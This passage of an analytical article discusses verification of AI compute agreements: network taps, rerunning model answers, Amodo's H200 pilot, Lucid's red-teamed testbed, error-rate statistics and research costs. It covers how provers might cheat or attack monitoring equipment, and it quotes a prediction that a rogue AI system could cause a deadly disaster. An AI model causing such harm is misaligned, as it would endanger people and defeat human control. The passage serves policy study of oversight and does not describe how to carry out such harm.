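The Berkeley participants mostly agreed on a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth building. Like Cankaya's design, it would add devices to existing data centres and use a sealed verification cluster.

People at the workshop became more interested in small demonstrations because ordinary components seemed close enough to those a treaty would need. For the tap, a team could use a smartNIC, which is a network card with its own programmable processor, or build a device around an FPGA. A smartNIC is easier to experiment with but less secure than an FPGA, so a demonstration with smartNICs could show that the method works without showing that the device is safe from takeover by an attacker.

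Amodo is building a pilot of this kind. The company says the pilot runs on a rack of H200s and combines network taps with DiFR, which compares a model's answers with a rerun while allowing for rounding differences. Amodo is also working on taps, packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. It has published measurements for its memory wipes, but the article gives no results, costs or completion date for the pilot.

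The pilot could test whether the verification cluster can match tapped traffic with the right questions and answers, which it must do before it can rerun them. Separate tests of taps and reruns cannot show this. Encryption may make the matching harder. Cankaya says his team found possible conflicts over encrypted network traffic with Security Level 5, a standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable state hackers. For example, if the tap hashes encrypted data, the prover will later have to reproduce that encrypted data exactly and also supply the readable version.

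A rack could also run much larger models than those in the published experiments, which had at most 32 billion parameters. With 32 H200s, it would have about 4.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Amodo does not say which models it plans to use.

One rack will provide less evidence about rare errors. If Amodo reran 30,000 honest answers and all of them passed, the true rate of false failures would probably be below 0.01%, by the same calculation as for sampled requests. Limiting violations to 1,000 a day in Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips would take about 51 million checks a day. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 5,100 honest answers would fail every day. To show that there would be no more than ten false failures a day, the pilot would need about 15 million reruns without a failure.

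The pilot also can't show how the system would work between rivals if Amodo runs both the rack and the equipment that checks it. Amodo's engineers could ask each other about a strange result, whereas two states would have to decide how much each could see during an investigation. Amodo could make the test more realistic by having another organisation run the rack, keep its records secret and try to cheat.

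### Lucid's test site

Lucid Computing, a startup, is running what Amodo's article calls an "adversarial testbed". Lucid has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. The article does not name the government or report any findings. These descriptions come from companies with an interest in the technology's success.

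If the arrangement works as described, a company could not make its system look better than it is by leaving out tests it expected to fail or by publishing only the attacks it had stopped. Publishing successful attacks does give would-be cheats useful information, but a state practising on its own copy would discover many of the same attacks anyway, and other teams designing equipment would learn which faults to fix.

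A red team that breaks into a system has clearly found a fault. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. Suppose five people spend six months on a system without finding a way through, which is 2.5 person-years of work. If successful attacks turn up at random and at a steady rate, the 95% upper limit is

3 / 2.5 = 1.2 successful attacks per person-year

A state that assigned 100 people to the same task for a year might therefore still find as many as 120 faults. The model is crude because attackers usually find the easiest faults first, but it shows that a small team's failure is weak evidence that a state would fail too. The verifier would get more assurance from tests by several independent teams, especially if some had full access to the designs.

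Such results also go out of date. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling about every five months. At that rate they would increase about fivefold in a year, and an attacker with the latest AI might find faults the red team had missed. Lucid's site would have to keep retesting its equipment, even if the equipment had not changed.

The red team should also try to use the verification equipment to steal from the prover. The Berkeley participants stressed that a monitoring system must not give hackers new ways into a data centre, and they considered moving confidential data into the verification cluster one of the main challenges. A team that only tried to hide forbidden work would miss these attacks, which might be the ones a prover cares about most.

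A research cluster is a convenient place to test verification instruments because its owner has agreed to the tests. Commercial operators would want to know how often the instruments interrupted service and who would pay when they did. Researchers could measure the interruptions at a test site, but they would need a trial in a working data centre to see how customers and staff dealt with them.

### Time and cost to readiness

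David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools are not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but participants at AViD had reached a similar view of many of the methods. They thought, however, that recent advances were making stronger systems technically feasible.

David argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. If he is right, early research would greatly reduce the amount of permitted inference lost under an agreement. For example, if it cut the time needed to finish the equipment after a shutdown began from 18 months to six, people would have an extra year of permitted inference.

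Verification tools could be needed with very little warning. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he expected a rogue AI system to cause a disaster with many deaths, after which Trump and Xi would deal with each other directly. He considers a formal treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In such a crisis, the United States would want to make sure that China had stopped, but Harris said it lacks the technology to do so confidently.

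Harris is more pessimistic than David about what inspectors and satellites could do. Their disagreement is probably about hidden data centres, because confirming that a known one has no power is fairly easy. Neither pilot would do much to help find hidden ones, since both test equipment in known locations. The pilots are more relevant to the next stage, when the two countries want to restart some of their chips without allowing training.

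Published estimates of time and cost are rough. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years, assuming a serious effort by states. Plan A's supporters expect to spend single-digit billions of dollars on hardware, but that would pay only for installing a system after the research is done.

The research would probably cost much less than the equipment. Fifty full-time staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year. Doubling their number for three years would add $45 million, or 1.5% of a $3 billion equipment bill. Even a tenfold increase in staff would cost much less than replacing equipment found to be insecure after states had installed it.

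More money would not shorten every step. New staff need time to learn the field. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a new chip with fixed circuits for its taps, and such a chip can easily take more than a year to design and manufacture. If a red team then found a fault in the circuits, the engineers would have to make another version.
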